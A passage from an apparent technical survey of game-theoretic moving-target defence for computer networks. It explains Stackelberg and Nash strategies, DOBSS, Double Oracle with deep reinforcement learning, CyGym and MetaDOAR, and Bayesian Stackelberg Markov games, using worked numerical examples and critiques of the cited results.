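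Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. De Nittis and colleagues report that the pessimistic case also takes polynomial time with one follower, though the method is much more complicated. A linear program can find a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, but finding one in general-sum games is harder. That problem is PPAD-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every such game. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore use a solver that finds approximate equilibria. General-sum games can also have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs.

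The best commitment becomes hard to compute when the defender faces several types of attacker. Suppose that some attackers in the example have only exploit a. The defender should still run A two-thirds of the time if their share of all attackers is below 2/7, and should always run B if it is higher. Its average loss is 2.67 when their share is a quarter and 2 when it is a half.

The number of response combinations the defender has to consider grows with the number of types and exploits. Three types with 100 exploits each give a million combinations. The 2006 method would solve a million linear programs, each with about a million constraints.

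Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, replaced these with a single mixed-integer linear program, one in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, DOBSS, gives each exploit j of each attacker type a variable q(j) that equals 1 if that type uses the exploit and 0 if not. For each type, v is the most that the attacker can earn, and M is a very large number. The key constraint is

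0 ≤ v − (average payoff of exploit j) ≤ (1 − q(j)) × M

The left half ensures that no exploit gives the attacker a payoff above v. When q(j) = 1, the right half becomes zero, so the chosen exploit's payoff must equal v. When q(j) = 0, the right half is so large that it has no effect. The defender's expected payoff includes products of its probabilities and the q variables, which a linear program can't contain, so the team replaced each product with a new variable.

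The problem is NP-hard, so it has no known polynomial-time method. In the worst case DOBSS still explores every combination, but each step involves a far smaller program, and the solver usually discards most combinations early.

Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a security robot that patrols houses against several types of robber. With two houses and 14 types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds, and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved 14 within 400 seconds. With seven houses and more than eight types, DOBSS rarely finished within half an hour. Games for moving-target defence often have few configurations, which makes them easier to solve. Sengupta and Kambhampati solved the web-application game, with three attacker types and more than 300 exploits, in under a second.

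The robot experiments also compared commitment with the best Nash equilibrium. Both gave the defender the same payoff with two or three houses, but with four, the Nash payoff was almost 8 percent lower on average. This gap is much smaller than in the two-configuration game, so the value of commitment depends heavily on the payoffs.

### Does the attacker know the odds?

Sengupta and Kambhampati assume that every type of attacker knows the defender's policy. The defender has to deploy its system first, and they consider a threat model too weak if the attacker has no information about how that system moves. They extend the strong Stackelberg equilibrium to games with many states and several attacker types.

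Eghtesad and colleagues use Nash equilibrium for the server-control game, arguing that the Stackelberg approach doesn't apply because neither player observes the other's actions. That reason is insufficient, because a Stackelberg attacker needs to know the defender's odds, not its current draw, which the attacker never sees in the two-configuration game either. The better argument for Nash is that the attacker would struggle to learn the defender's policy. It notices a reimage only when it loses a server or probes again, and the defender's rule depends on the state of ten servers. An attacker who had obtained the defender's software, or watched many similar networks, might still know the rule.

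Eghtesad and colleagues also describe their aim as optimising one player's strategy against an opponent who best-responds to it, and they treat this as equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium. The two are equivalent in zero-sum games. In general-sum games, however, this optimisation gives the Stackelberg solution, which lowers the defender's loss in the two-configuration game from 2.86 to 1.33.

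In a security game, the defender protects some targets and the attacker strikes one. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender's SSE strategy is also a Nash strategy if any resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group. The defender can then use the SSE strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The two-configuration game is an example, with running A protecting against exploit b. The defender runs A two-thirds of the time in both equilibria, and only the attacker's behaviour differs.

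The proof doesn't cover every moving-target defence, because each configuration blocks a set of exploits and the defender usually can't choose to block only some of them. Korzhyk and colleagues found counterexamples when the defender can't protect only part of a group of targets, although such games were extremely rare in their tests. The Nash and Stackelberg solutions differed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once, as an attacker working through many servers does.

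Paruchuri and colleagues give an example in which the leader's payoff differs widely between the two solutions. The leader chooses between two rows of a payoff table, and the first row is better for the leader whatever the follower does. In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader plays the first row and earns 2. A leader who commits to tossing a coin between the rows sometimes has to play the worse row, but the commitment changes the follower's best choice and the leader earns 3.5.

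In the two-configuration game, a defender who assumes the attacker can see its odds runs A 66 percent of the time and expects to lose 1.36. If the attacker can't see the odds and plays its Nash mix, the defender loses 2.86. It would lose the same with any other odds, so its only mistake is underestimating the loss. But if the attacker favours exploit a for some unrelated reason, the defender can lose up to 6.6.

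A defender who expects the attacker to see nothing runs A exactly two-thirds of the time. If the attacker does see the odds, running A even slightly more often than that lowers the defender's payoff by 6.67. The defender should therefore run A slightly less often, even if it believes the Nash model, because this doesn't lower its payoff against the Nash attacker and protects it against one that sees the odds.

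Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between, because they have to estimate the odds from the configurations they have seen. Suppose an attacker has seen 100 past configurations and uses exploit a if A came up at least 67 times. A defender who plays A with probability 0.66 will face exploit a about 46 percent of the time, because the attacker's sample is noisy, and will lose about 3.8 on average, which is worse than at the Nash equilibrium. If the defender lowers that probability to 0.55, the attacker uses exploit a only about 1 percent of the time, and the defender loses about 1.8. The smaller the attacker's sample, the further the defender has to stay from the tipping point.

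The defender can also choose its odds without predicting the attacker. If it runs A two-sevenths of the time, it loses at most 2.86 per period on average whatever the attacker does, since 10 × 2/7 and 4 × 5/7 both equal 20/7. It needs to know only its own losses to calculate these odds. But against an attacker who sees the odds, it loses about 1.5 more per period than it has to.

### Learning from attacks without modelling the attacker's goals

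Computing either equilibrium requires the attacker's payoffs, which defenders rarely know. Viswanathan and colleagues treat the choice of configuration as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best by playing. Their algorithm, FPL-MTD, estimates the average reward from each configuration. In most periods, it reduces each estimate by a random amount and by a penalty for switching from the current configuration, then deploys the configuration with the highest result. The random amounts make the choice hard to predict. Occasionally it picks a configuration uniformly at random, so that it keeps learning about all of them.

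In the two-configuration game without switching costs, a standard bandit method would do about as well in the long run as the better fixed configuration against the attacks that occurred. If a fraction q of the attacks used exploit a, that configuration loses the smaller of 10q and 4(1 − q) on average, which is never more than 2.86. The defender therefore gets the Nash value without knowing any payoffs in advance. It has no guarantee of reaching 1.33, because the method does not account for how its probabilities of choosing each configuration influence the attacker.

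Bose and colleagues proved that, in moving-target defence, even this guarantee is lost once moves carry a penalty and the attacker remembers the past. An attacker could, for example, leave the defender alone forever if the first configuration was A, but keep attacking if it was B. A defender who started with B would then never do as well as one who had always run A. In experiments on data from a public vulnerability database, the method of Viswanathan and colleagues nevertheless performed as well as methods that use much more information.

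Bose and colleagues point out that a bandit method ignores how the current configuration affects later options. They instead use a factored Markov decision process, which describes each configuration by its parts, such as its language and its database. This lets them store costs and attack risks by part instead of listing every combination.

Their defender learns after each period whether an attack succeeded and, where possible, which type of attacker was responsible. It counts only successes, so it estimates how often each type attacks each configuration by dividing the count by that type's success rate. Three successes by a type that succeeds 10 percent of the time suggest 30 attempts, while six successes by a type that succeeds 60 percent of the time suggest 10. The defender gives older successes less weight. When the system detects unusual activity, the defender recomputes its policy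 from the latest estimates.

This approach suits attackers who are irrational or whose goals are unknown. But the defender still needs success rates and losses for each type, and it has to detect successful attacks, which a careful intruder will try to hide. The approach also assumes that the attacker's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. A strategic attacker can change its behaviour as soon as the defender has adapted, forcing the defender to learn again.

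### When the players see different games

In the models so far, the attacker knew its own payoffs, even when the defender did not know them. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It uses a hypergame, in which each player acts on its own picture of the game. The attacker has only a vague idea of the system and draws its beliefs from a known distribution. The defender knows both the true system and that distribution.

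Suppose the attacker in the two-configuration game wrongly believes that exploit b is worth 16. It then prefers b until the defender runs A more than 80 percent of the time, so a defender who knows about this mistake can run A just under 80 percent of the time and lose only 0.8. If the attacker instead believes that b is worth 4, it switches to exploit a once the defender runs A more than half the time. The defender then has to run A just under half the time and loses 2. A defender who ignored this mistake and kept running A 66 percent of the time would face exploit a and lose 6.6.

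The defender benefits only as long as the attacker keeps misunderstanding the game. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for equilibria in which each player's strategy is a best response in the game as that player sees it, so that neither has a reason to doubt its view. Given the defender's best commitment, they provide a set of linear equations, and if these have a solution, the commitment is stable in this sense. They also show that such an equilibrium still holds if the defender is slightly wrong about the attacker's beliefs. To apply this, a defender needs to know how attackers misunderstand its system, which is usually harder to learn than their goals.

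### Controlling the attacker's payoff directly

*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the computation that commitment requires. It uses a type of strategy that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The defender chooses each action with probabilities that depend on what happened in the previous period. If it sets these probabilities correctly, the two players' long-run average payoffs must satisfy a linear equation that the defender has chosen, whatever the attacker does.

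In a simple example of the two-configuration game, the defender keeps its current configuration until an exploit succeeds. It then always switches from A to B, but switches from B to A only with probability 2/3. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so there are two successful attacks on A for every three on B. Over five successful attacks in this ratio, the defender loses 2 × 10 + 3 × 4 = 32 and the attacker gains 2 × 4 + 3 × 8 = 32. The defender's average loss therefore always equals the attacker's average gain.

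This control doesn't make the strategy good. An attacker who knows the rule can use b when it is sure that B is running, a in the next period, and then b again, because the server is always back on B by then. The defender loses 5.33 per period, which is more than if it had never left B. In the two-configuration game, the existence condition that Cheng and colleagues prove allows only rules that keep the defender on the same configuration until an exploit succeeds, so the attacker knows which configuration is live after every failed attack.

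Cheng and colleagues prove that a zero-determinant strategy can never beat the SSE strategy against an attacker who responds optimally, and they give conditions under which it does equally well. Where those conditions fail, they offer an optimisation problem for finding the best zero-determinant strategy. As printed, the problem lets the defender choose its preferred point on the line, although the attacker makes that choice. For the two-configuration game, the problem gives a loss of zero, which is impossible because the attacker can always earn at least 2.67.

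Their experiments, which simulated a defender moving a protection service between devices in a network, are more favourable to the zero-determinant strategy. The SSE strategy usually gave the defender a higher payoff, but the gap was small, and in some settings there was none. The zero-determinant strategy also did better than the SSE strategy in some tests against an opponent who switched between honest and malicious behaviour on a fixed schedule. This doesn't contradict the proof, since such an opponent isn't responding optimally.

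The main benefit of a zero-determinant strategy is speed. With K targets, the time to compute one grows roughly as K³, while their method for the SSE can take time proportional to 2 to the power K³. The exponential time applies to commitments that depend on the previous period's outcome. If the defender uses the same odds in every period and faces one type of attacker, finding the SSE takes only K linear programs. The device model also averages the loss from moving the service over all its possible previous locations, so the strategy can't favour moves that lose little from the service's current location.

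## Computing a strategy with Double Oracle and deep reinforcement learning

The methods in the previous section start from a table that lists every strategy of both players. That table is too large to write out for the server-control game, where a strategy picks an action for every combination of probe counts and waiting times across ten servers. Researchers instead use learning programs that find good strategies a few at a time. Training the defender and the attacker against each other at the same time, though the obvious method, tends not to settle on stable strategies.

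### Why simultaneous training goes round in circles

In a small invented example, a company has three servers, X, Y and Z, worth 6, 3 and 1. The defender protects one server and the attacker attacks one, and neither sees the other's choice. If the attacker hits an unprotected server, the attacker gains its value and the defender loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the defender's loss.

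| | Attack X | Attack Y | Attack Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect X | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Protect Y | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Protect Z | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose each player keeps switching to the choice that does best against the opponent's last move. The defender protects X, so the attacker goes for Y. The defender then protects Y, so the attacker returns to X, and the cycle repeats.

Reinforcement learning takes smaller steps but has the same difficulty. A Q-value is useful only if future rewards resemble past ones. While the attacker favours Y, the defender's program learns that protecting Y earns a high reward. But the attacker's program also learns that attacking Y no longer does, and by the time the defender's estimates are accurate, the attacker has switched away from Y.

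Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this method independent reinforcement learning, because each learner treats its opponent as part of the environment. Many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees when the environment changes as they learn. The policies also overfit, so a player does worse against opponents it didn't train with. Lanctot and colleagues found that overfitting got worse as players saw less of their environment. This is a concern for moving-target defence, because the defender may not know which servers it has lost.

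One remedy is to compute an equilibrium during training. In *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025), a single network estimates a payoff table for the current situation, with a value for every pair of attacker and defender actions. The program finds a Nash equilibrium of that table and trains each player to imitate its equilibrium strategy. The resulting policies outperformed a rule-based baseline in CybORG, a simulator for training automated network defenders, but occasional large rewards still made training unstable.

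### Double Oracle step by step

Double Oracle avoids the problem by holding the opponent still while a player learns. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places sensors to spot it. The algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

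1. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each player, search the full game for the best response to the opponent's solution.
3. Add these responses to the lists, and stop if both were already there.

An oracle is any procedure that carries out the search in step 2. The algorithm needs one for each player, hence its name.

In the three-server game, Double Oracle can start with "protect X" and "attack X" as the only strategies. This small game has one outcome, a loss of 0. Protecting X is already a best reply to an attack on X, but the attacker can gain 3 by attacking Y, so the algorithm adds "attack Y" to the attacker's list.

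In the second round, the defender can still only protect X. The attacker therefore attacks Y, and the defender loses 3. The defender's best reply is to protect Y, so it adds that strategy to its list.

In the third round both players choose between X and Y. If the defender protects X with probability p, it loses 6(1 − p) on average when the attacker attacks X and 3p when the attacker attacks Y. These are equal at p = 2/3, where the loss is 2. By the same reasoning, the attacker attacks X a third of the time. The oracles then search the full game again. Attacking Z would earn the attacker only 1, and protecting Z would raise the defender's loss to 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 4. Neither player has anything to add, so the algorithm stops, having solved the full game without adding Z to either player's list.

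Each round also gives a lower and an upper limit on the value of the game, which together limit how far the current answer can be from the true one. The lower limit is the loss when the defender replies optimally to the attacker's current mix, and the upper limit is the loss when the attacker replies optimally to the defender's current mix. In the example the limits are 0 and 3 in the first two rounds, and both are 2 in the third. McMahan and colleagues use these limits to prove that the algorithm finds optimal mixes. When neither player can improve on its current mix, the limits are equal and both mixes are optimal. The algorithm always reaches this point because a finite game has only finitely many strategies to add.

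In the worst case, Double Oracle adds every strategy before it stops, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three moves. It saves work when most strategies are bad, as in the robot's case, where few of the possible paths are worth considering. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, Double Oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds, while solving the whole game as one linear program took 8,713 seconds. The linear program ran short of memory in that test, which exaggerated the gap. On a smaller map with 32 placements, Double Oracle took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8 seconds.

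### A trained network as the oracle

The robot's oracle was an ordinary shortest-path program. No comparably simple method exists for the server-control game, but Double Oracle makes finding a best response easier by keeping the opponent's mix fixed during the search. The opponent then acts as a random part of the environment, so finding the best response becomes a reinforcement learning problem with a single learner.

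Lanctot and colleagues built policy-space response oracles (PSRO) on this idea. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. In each round, PSRO trains a new neural network for each player, drawing a policy from the opponent's current mix before each practice game. It then adds the networks to the players' lists, simulates the new pairings to fill in the payoff table, and computes new mixes from the table.

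PSRO allows different ways of computing the mix. If the program uses a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, PSRO is Double Oracle with trained networks. If each new policy responds only to the opponent's latest one, the three-server game cycles between X and Y again. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a network trained against the Nash equilibrium may handle the policies it leaves out badly, because the network never trains against them. In the three-server game, for example, a defender trained against the equilibrium attacker would never see an attack on Z. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every policy on the list at least a small probability during training.

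With a trained network, the algorithm can also stop before it reaches an equilibrium. If the attacker's network failed to discover Y in the first round of the example, neither player would have anything to add. The algorithm would stop with the defender always on X and a supposed loss of 0, although an attacker could take 3.

If each network came within a known amount ε of the best response, the result would be an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Deep reinforcement learning provides no such bound, so *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which trains networks for one side of a game, calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". The paper notes that a policy that concedes no captures must still be a true best response, because the learning side aims to concede as few as possible.

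### The oracle for the server-control game

Eghtesad and colleagues apply this method to the ten-server game. They start the lists with simple rules from Prakash and Wellman. The attacker can do nothing, probe a random server it does not hold, probe the one it has already probed most, or probe that one only while it holds fewer than half the servers.

The defender has five rules. It can do nothing, reimage a random server every four steps, or reimage the most-probed server every four steps. It can also reimage when it estimates that it controls fewer than eight servers. The fifth rule, Probe-Count-or-Period (PCP), reimages any server that has received more than seven probes or has gone without a probe for some time.

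In each round, the program finds an equilibrium of the game limited to the current lists of policies and trains a new attacker against the defender's mix. It then recomputes the equilibrium and trains a new defender against the attacker's mix. It stops when neither new policy earns a higher reward than that player's current mix.

The oracle uses deep Q-learning. A Q-table would need a row for each of the defender's roughly 10⁹³ possible observations, because each server has three counters that can each take up to a thousand values. The neural network has two layers of 32 units and only a few thousand parameters. It takes four numbers per server as input and estimates a Q-value for each of the 11 actions, which are to act on one of the ten servers or to do nothing.

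Two of the defender's four numbers are the times since the last probe and the last reimage, which make up for the network's lack of memory.

Each training run consists of 500 games of 1,000 steps. The learner starts by acting at random and reduces the share of random actions to 2 percent over the first fifth of the run. Eghtesad and colleagues compute the equilibria with an approximate solver called Global Newton. The payoff tables stay small, with 72 pairings of eight attacker strategies and nine defender strategies after four training runs per player.

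The discount factor matters because both players lose something when they act and benefit only later. Eghtesad and colleagues point out that with a typical value such as 0.9, the best policy may be to do nothing. For example, against a defender who never reimages, holding one server instead of none adds 0.109 to the attacker's score at each step. Capturing that first server takes between five and six probes on average, and each probe subtracts 0.2 from the score. With a discount factor of 0.9, the probes lower the attacker's total discounted score by 0.85 and the server raises it by only 0.70. Further servers also add less than their probes subtract, so the attacker should leave even an undefended network alone. With 0.99, the probes subtract 1.09 and the server adds 10.4. Eghtesad and colleagues use 0.99, although it makes learning slower and less stable.

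### What the training achieved

The payoffs settled after about four training runs per player. A run takes about 1.5 hours, and Eghtesad and colleagues report a total of six hours, although eight runs one after another would take 12. Training slows as the lists grow. The first attacker trained at 132 steps a second and the fourth at 52, because the opponent increasingly used neural networks, which take longer to run than simple rules. A finished policy chooses an action in milliseconds.

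In their preprint, Eghtesad and colleagues list three runs of the main setting, in which the attacker wants to disrupt and the defender wants availability. The defender scored between 87.3 and 88.7, and the attacker between 46.5 and 49.1. In the version published in 2020, they report eight-run averages of 88.92 for the defender and 47.81 for the attacker, with standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.77.

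By the scoring formula, 88.7 corresponds to steadily keeping about 61 percent of the servers online and under control, so even the equilibrium defence leaves the defender without about four of its ten servers. The attacker would hold or keep offline the other 39 percent, which is worth 0.72 a step. If it also probes at every step, it gets 0.52 a step, or about 52 over the whole game. The attacker's reported scores are a little lower, as expected, because it starts with no servers and the early steps count most.

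The training hardly changed the equilibrium payoffs. With only the simple rules, the defender always uses PCP and the attacker probes only while it holds fewer than half the servers. The defender scores 88.81 and the attacker 46.38. The payoff table in the published paper allows a closer comparison of PCP with the learned mix. Each cell gives the attacker's score followed by the defender's.

| Attacker | Against PCP | Against the learned defender |
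|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 26.89, 98.20 | 33.23, 97.47 |
| Probes the most-probed server | 36.58, 93.01 | 45.87, 87.84 |
| Probes a random server | 44.43, 89.48 | 45.91, 88.16 |
| Probes only while holding under half | 46.38, 88.81 | 45.91, 87.91 |
| Learned mix | 45.76, 91.32 | 45.23, 92.38 |

PCP gives the defender a higher score than the learned mix against all four simple attackers, and the learned mix does better only against the learned attacker. The best argument for the training is that PCP appears much weaker against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The first attacker that the program trained played only against PCP, and its average reward over several runs was 0.672. If that is the reward per step, as its scale suggests, it corresponds to a score of about 67, far above the 46.38 that the best simple attacker gets against PCP.

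Eghtesad and colleagues conclude from this table that neither player can gain by leaving the learned mix. Within the table, this holds for the defender, but the attacker scores 45.23 with its learned mix and 45.91 by probing random servers, a strategy on its list from the start. The gap is small and could be noise in the simulated payoffs, but the result is at best an approximate equilibrium. The defender's score of 92.38 is also higher than in any run the preprint lists for the main setting.

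Lowering the penalty for probes mostly benefited the attacker. When Eghtesad and colleagues cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 per probe, the attacker's score rose to about 63, and the defender's was 86.3 in one run and 87.4 in another. An attacker who probes at every step loses 15 fewer points (0.15 × 100), which explains nearly all of the attacker's gain.

In a robustness test in the published version, a defender trained for the higher penalty played an attacker trained for the lower one and scored 88.18, about as much as when it was trained for the correct penalty. The test was easy to pass because the penalty had little effect on the defender's score.

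### Could the algorithm have found a different equilibrium?

In a general-sum game, Double Oracle stops at the first equilibrium it reaches, and other equilibria may have quite different payoffs. In this invented game, the defender's payoff is listed first.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence I | −2, 3 | −5, 2 |
| Defence II | −4, 1 | −3, 4 |

If the lists start with defence I and attack 1, neither player wants to change, so the algorithm stops at once and the defender loses 2. If they start with defence II and attack 2, it also stops at once, but the defender loses 3.

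To check whether this happens in the server-control game, Eghtesad and colleagues repeated the experiment with only "do nothing" in each player's list. Three runs gave the defender between 88.9 and 90.2 and the attacker between 46.3 and 50.7. They conclude that the choice of equilibrium does not matter in practice.

Six runs are weak evidence for that. If the algorithm ended at a different equilibrium in one run out of five, six runs would miss it about a quarter of the time. All three runs that started from "do nothing" also gave the defender more than any of the three that started from the simple rules, though the averages differ by only 1.5 points. Eghtesad and colleagues later did eight runs from each start, and sixteen runs would miss such an equilibrium only about 3 percent of the time. But all the runs used the same learning algorithm and the same solver, so they could not reveal an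 equilibrium that this procedure cannot reach.

Runs with similar payoffs may also have found different strategies. In a general-sum game, a defender's strategy from one equilibrium may do badly against an attacker's strategy from another. Pairing defenders from some runs with attackers from others would show whether this happens.

### When the attacker stays away

In eight of the preprint's other settings, the attacker's equilibrium score is the same as if it had never probed. Four of these are the control/confidentiality settings, and in the other four the attacker wants control and the defender wants availability. In three of those last four, each probe lowers the attacker's score by less than in the main setting, but the attacker must control more servers before its score rises steeply.

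In the four settings with availability, the defender also gets the highest possible score, so it hardly ever takes a server offline. The threat of reimaging is enough to keep the attacker away. In FlipIt, the defender had to keep moving to deter the attacker because it could not see an attack coming, but here it sees every probe and can wait for one before reimaging.

A defender with the highest possible score has certainly found a best response, just like the capture-the-flag team that concedes nothing. The attacker's result is less certain, because its network found nothing better than leaving the servers alone, and a network that had failed to learn how to attack would get the same scores.

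### Acting on many devices at once

Deep Q-learning needs one output per action, which is easy with 11 actions. But a defender who can act on any group of devices at once has over a million possible groups in a network of 20 devices. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) replaces the best-response step to handle this many choices.

CyGym is a simulator in which the defender can clean or upgrade devices, scan for intruders, cut connections, or restore the whole network from a saved copy, so moving is only part of the defence. The defender earns points when devices complete ordinary work, which many of these actions interrupt. The main experiments imitate Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The simulated network starts with 10 devices, some already controlled by the attacker, and can grow to 20.

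The algorithm, DOAR, keeps the Double Oracle loop but trains two networks for each best response. The actor proposes actions, and the critic estimates the Q-value of any action. Actions taken straight from the actor tend to be poor, because it sets each part of an action separately. DOAR therefore uses the critic to score every action on each device alone, keeps the five best for each device and draws one of them, favouring higher scores. It then merges these choices into one action on a group of devices.

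As Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge, this can miss actions that are useful only in combination, such as attacks on two devices that are each of little use alone. The merged action also has a single type, so if the best move is to clean one device and upgrade another, the procedure applies one of the two to both.

Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that this is good enough because Double Oracle needs only a better response, not the best one. In a finite game, this is true if the search finds an improvement whenever one exists, because the lists then keep growing until no improvement is left. DOAR's search is not guaranteed to find an improvement when one exists.

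In one experiment the attacker had an exploit that the defender did not know about. Against the learned attacker, the learned defender lost 32 points, a defender who acted at random lost 73, and one who did nothing lost 108. A defender who followed a fixed timetable, with a scan every seven days and a full reset every 30, lost 1,500. The same defender lost 1,486 when nobody attacked, so almost all of the loss came from the defence itself.

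The learned attacker was less reliable against defenders outside the equilibrium. In the version without the unknown exploit, it scored 840 against the fixed timetable, while a random attacker scored 1,044. Lanctot and colleagues predicted this weakness for policies trained only against an equilibrium mix.

### Up to 10,000 devices

DOAR scores actions on every device, so each decision takes longer as the network grows. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) introduces MetaDOAR, which adds a filter that picks a few promising devices before DOAR begins its search. MetaDOAR scores actions on one device in a network of 10 and on four in a network of 10,000.

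The filter gives each device a score based on how many connections it has, whether the player can see it, whether the attacker owns it, and what the player currently observes. It learns to make the average score of the chosen devices match the reward that followed. A device's score therefore rises whenever it was chosen and the reward was high, even if it contributed nothing.

MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them when the situation looks nearly the same. It discards a device's stored estimates when that device or a neighbour changes, and it deletes all stored estimates at regular intervals because small changes elsewhere in the network can add up.

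Lanier and Vorobeychik tested the two systems on networks of different sizes. The scores are the average player payoff per device at equilibrium, with the error over two runs.

| Devices in the network | Devices considered per step by MetaDOAR | DOAR | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 24.88 ± 24.86 | 51.52 ± 23.49 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 ± 0.245 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.140 ± 0.007 |
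| 10,000 | 4 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

MetaDOAR scored higher than DOAR and five other learning methods at every size. With 10 devices, MetaDOAR's lead over DOAR is about as large as the error bars.

These scores average the attacker's payoff with the defender's, so they do not show that the defence improved. The average would always be zero in a zero-sum game, so the scores must come from general-sum rewards like those in CyGym, although Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum. In the earlier CyGym experiment without the unknown exploit, the attacker scored 1,328 at equilibrium and the defender −14.7, for an average of about 657. Such an average mostly reflects the attacker's payoff and can rise while the defender's falls.

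The evidence that MetaDOAR can handle large networks is stronger. It used about 1.4 gigabytes of memory and built the payoff table in one to two milliseconds, and neither figure changed much as the network grew. Some competing methods ran out of memory or became far slower at 20,000 devices.

Lanier and Vorobeychik also prove that if leaving out devices loses at most Δ in any one state, the total loss from the filter is at most Δ / (1 − γ), or 100 × Δ with their discount factor of 0.99. The proof assumes exact Q-values, so it does not cover errors in the critic or in the stored estimates. It also does not show how to find Δ, which could be large if the filter picks four devices out of 10,000 and misses the one under attack.

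## Learning a strategy when the type of attacker is unknown

In the server-control game, the defender faces a single attacker with known actions and payoffs, and Double Oracle trains against that attacker. A public web application faces many types of attacker, from beginners running downloaded scripts to database specialists. The defender doesn't know which type will attack next, and a strategy that works well against one may do badly against another.

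### How a second type changes the best defence

In the two-configuration game, exploit a does damage of 10 on A and exploit b does damage of 4 on B. Against an attacker who has both exploits and knows how often each configuration runs, the defender should run A two-thirds of the time, for an average loss of 1.33.

Now suppose that a share w of attackers have only exploit a, which does the same damage as before. The rest have both exploits and use b as long as the defender runs A no more than two-thirds of the time. If the defender runs A with probability p, its average loss in that range is

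(1 − w) × 4(1 − p) + w × 10p = 4(1 − w) + (14w − 4) × p

The best odds change at w = 2/7 because the last term of this formula changes sign there. Below that share, the term is negative, so the defender should raise p to two-thirds. Above it, every use of A adds to the loss, so the defender should stay on B.

| Share of attackers with only exploit a | Best share of time on A | Loss at that share | Loss if the defender runs A two-thirds of the time |
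|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 2/3 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 2/7 | 0 or 2/3 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 5.60 |

The loss peaks at 2/7 because the attackers as a group then use exploit *a* in two-sevenths of their attacks, which is the attacker's Nash mix, and no odds the defender chooses up to two-thirds reduce the loss. A defender who ignores the less capable attackers loses nothing extra while they are rare, but loses seven times as much as necessary when they make up 80 percent of attackers.

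### The Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game

The example has types but no states, so it can't represent a switching cost that depends on the current configuration. The Markov games in earlier models have states but only one type of attacker. Sengupta and Kambhampati combined types and states in the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game (BSMG), which has the elements (P, S, Θ, A, τ, U, γ). Their main example is the web application with four software stacks.

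| Element | Meaning | In the web-application game |
|---|---|---|
| P | A defender, who leads, and an attacker, who may be any of several types | Three types: database hacker, script kiddie (a beginner) and mainstream hacker |
| S | The states | The four software stacks |
| Θ | For each state, the probability of meeting each type | The same probabilities in all four states |
| A | The actions available to each player in each state | The defender moves to any stack or stays; the types have 269, 34 and 48 attacks |
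| τ | The probability of each next state, given both players' actions | The next state is the stack the defender chose |
| U | The rewards of the defender and of each type | Damage from attacks, and the defender's switching costs |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.8 |

The defender's policy gives a probability for each action in each state. The solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium against attackers who all know this policy. Once the defender fixes its policy, each type of attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so it always has at least one deterministic best response.

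Sengupta and Kambhampati's algorithm draws a new attacker type at random at every step, so the defender can learn nothing from past attacks about who will attack next. This assumption suits a public website with many unrelated visitors. It suits a single patient intruder less well, because early attacks would reveal the intruder's type. Sengupta and Kambhampati advise a defender who can learn from a real adversary to update the type probabilities after each attack.

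### Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning

A defender that knows every element of the game can compute a policy directly. Sengupta and Kambhampati assume instead that the defender knows the states, the actions and the type probabilities, but has to learn the rewards and transitions by trying moves in a simulator. Their algorithm, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning (BSS-Q), keeps two Q-tables for each type, one for the defender and one for the attacker. Each entry gives the value of one combination of state, defender action and attack. The web-application game has four states, four defender actions and 351 attacks, so each player has 5,616 entries.

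An episode starts in a random state and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an attacker type i from the probabilities for the current state s.
2. Draw the defender's action and the attack from the current policies, with a small chance of a random choice so that both sides keep exploring.
3. Send both choices to the simulator, which returns a reward for each player and the next state s′.
4. Correct the defender's entry for this type as in ordinary Q-learning, but with the defender's value of s′ in place of the best Q-value there.
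5. Update the attacker's entry in the same way, with the attacker's reward and the attacker's value of s′.
6. Treat the Q-values in state s as the payoff tables of a one-shot game with all the types, solve it, and store the new policies and values.

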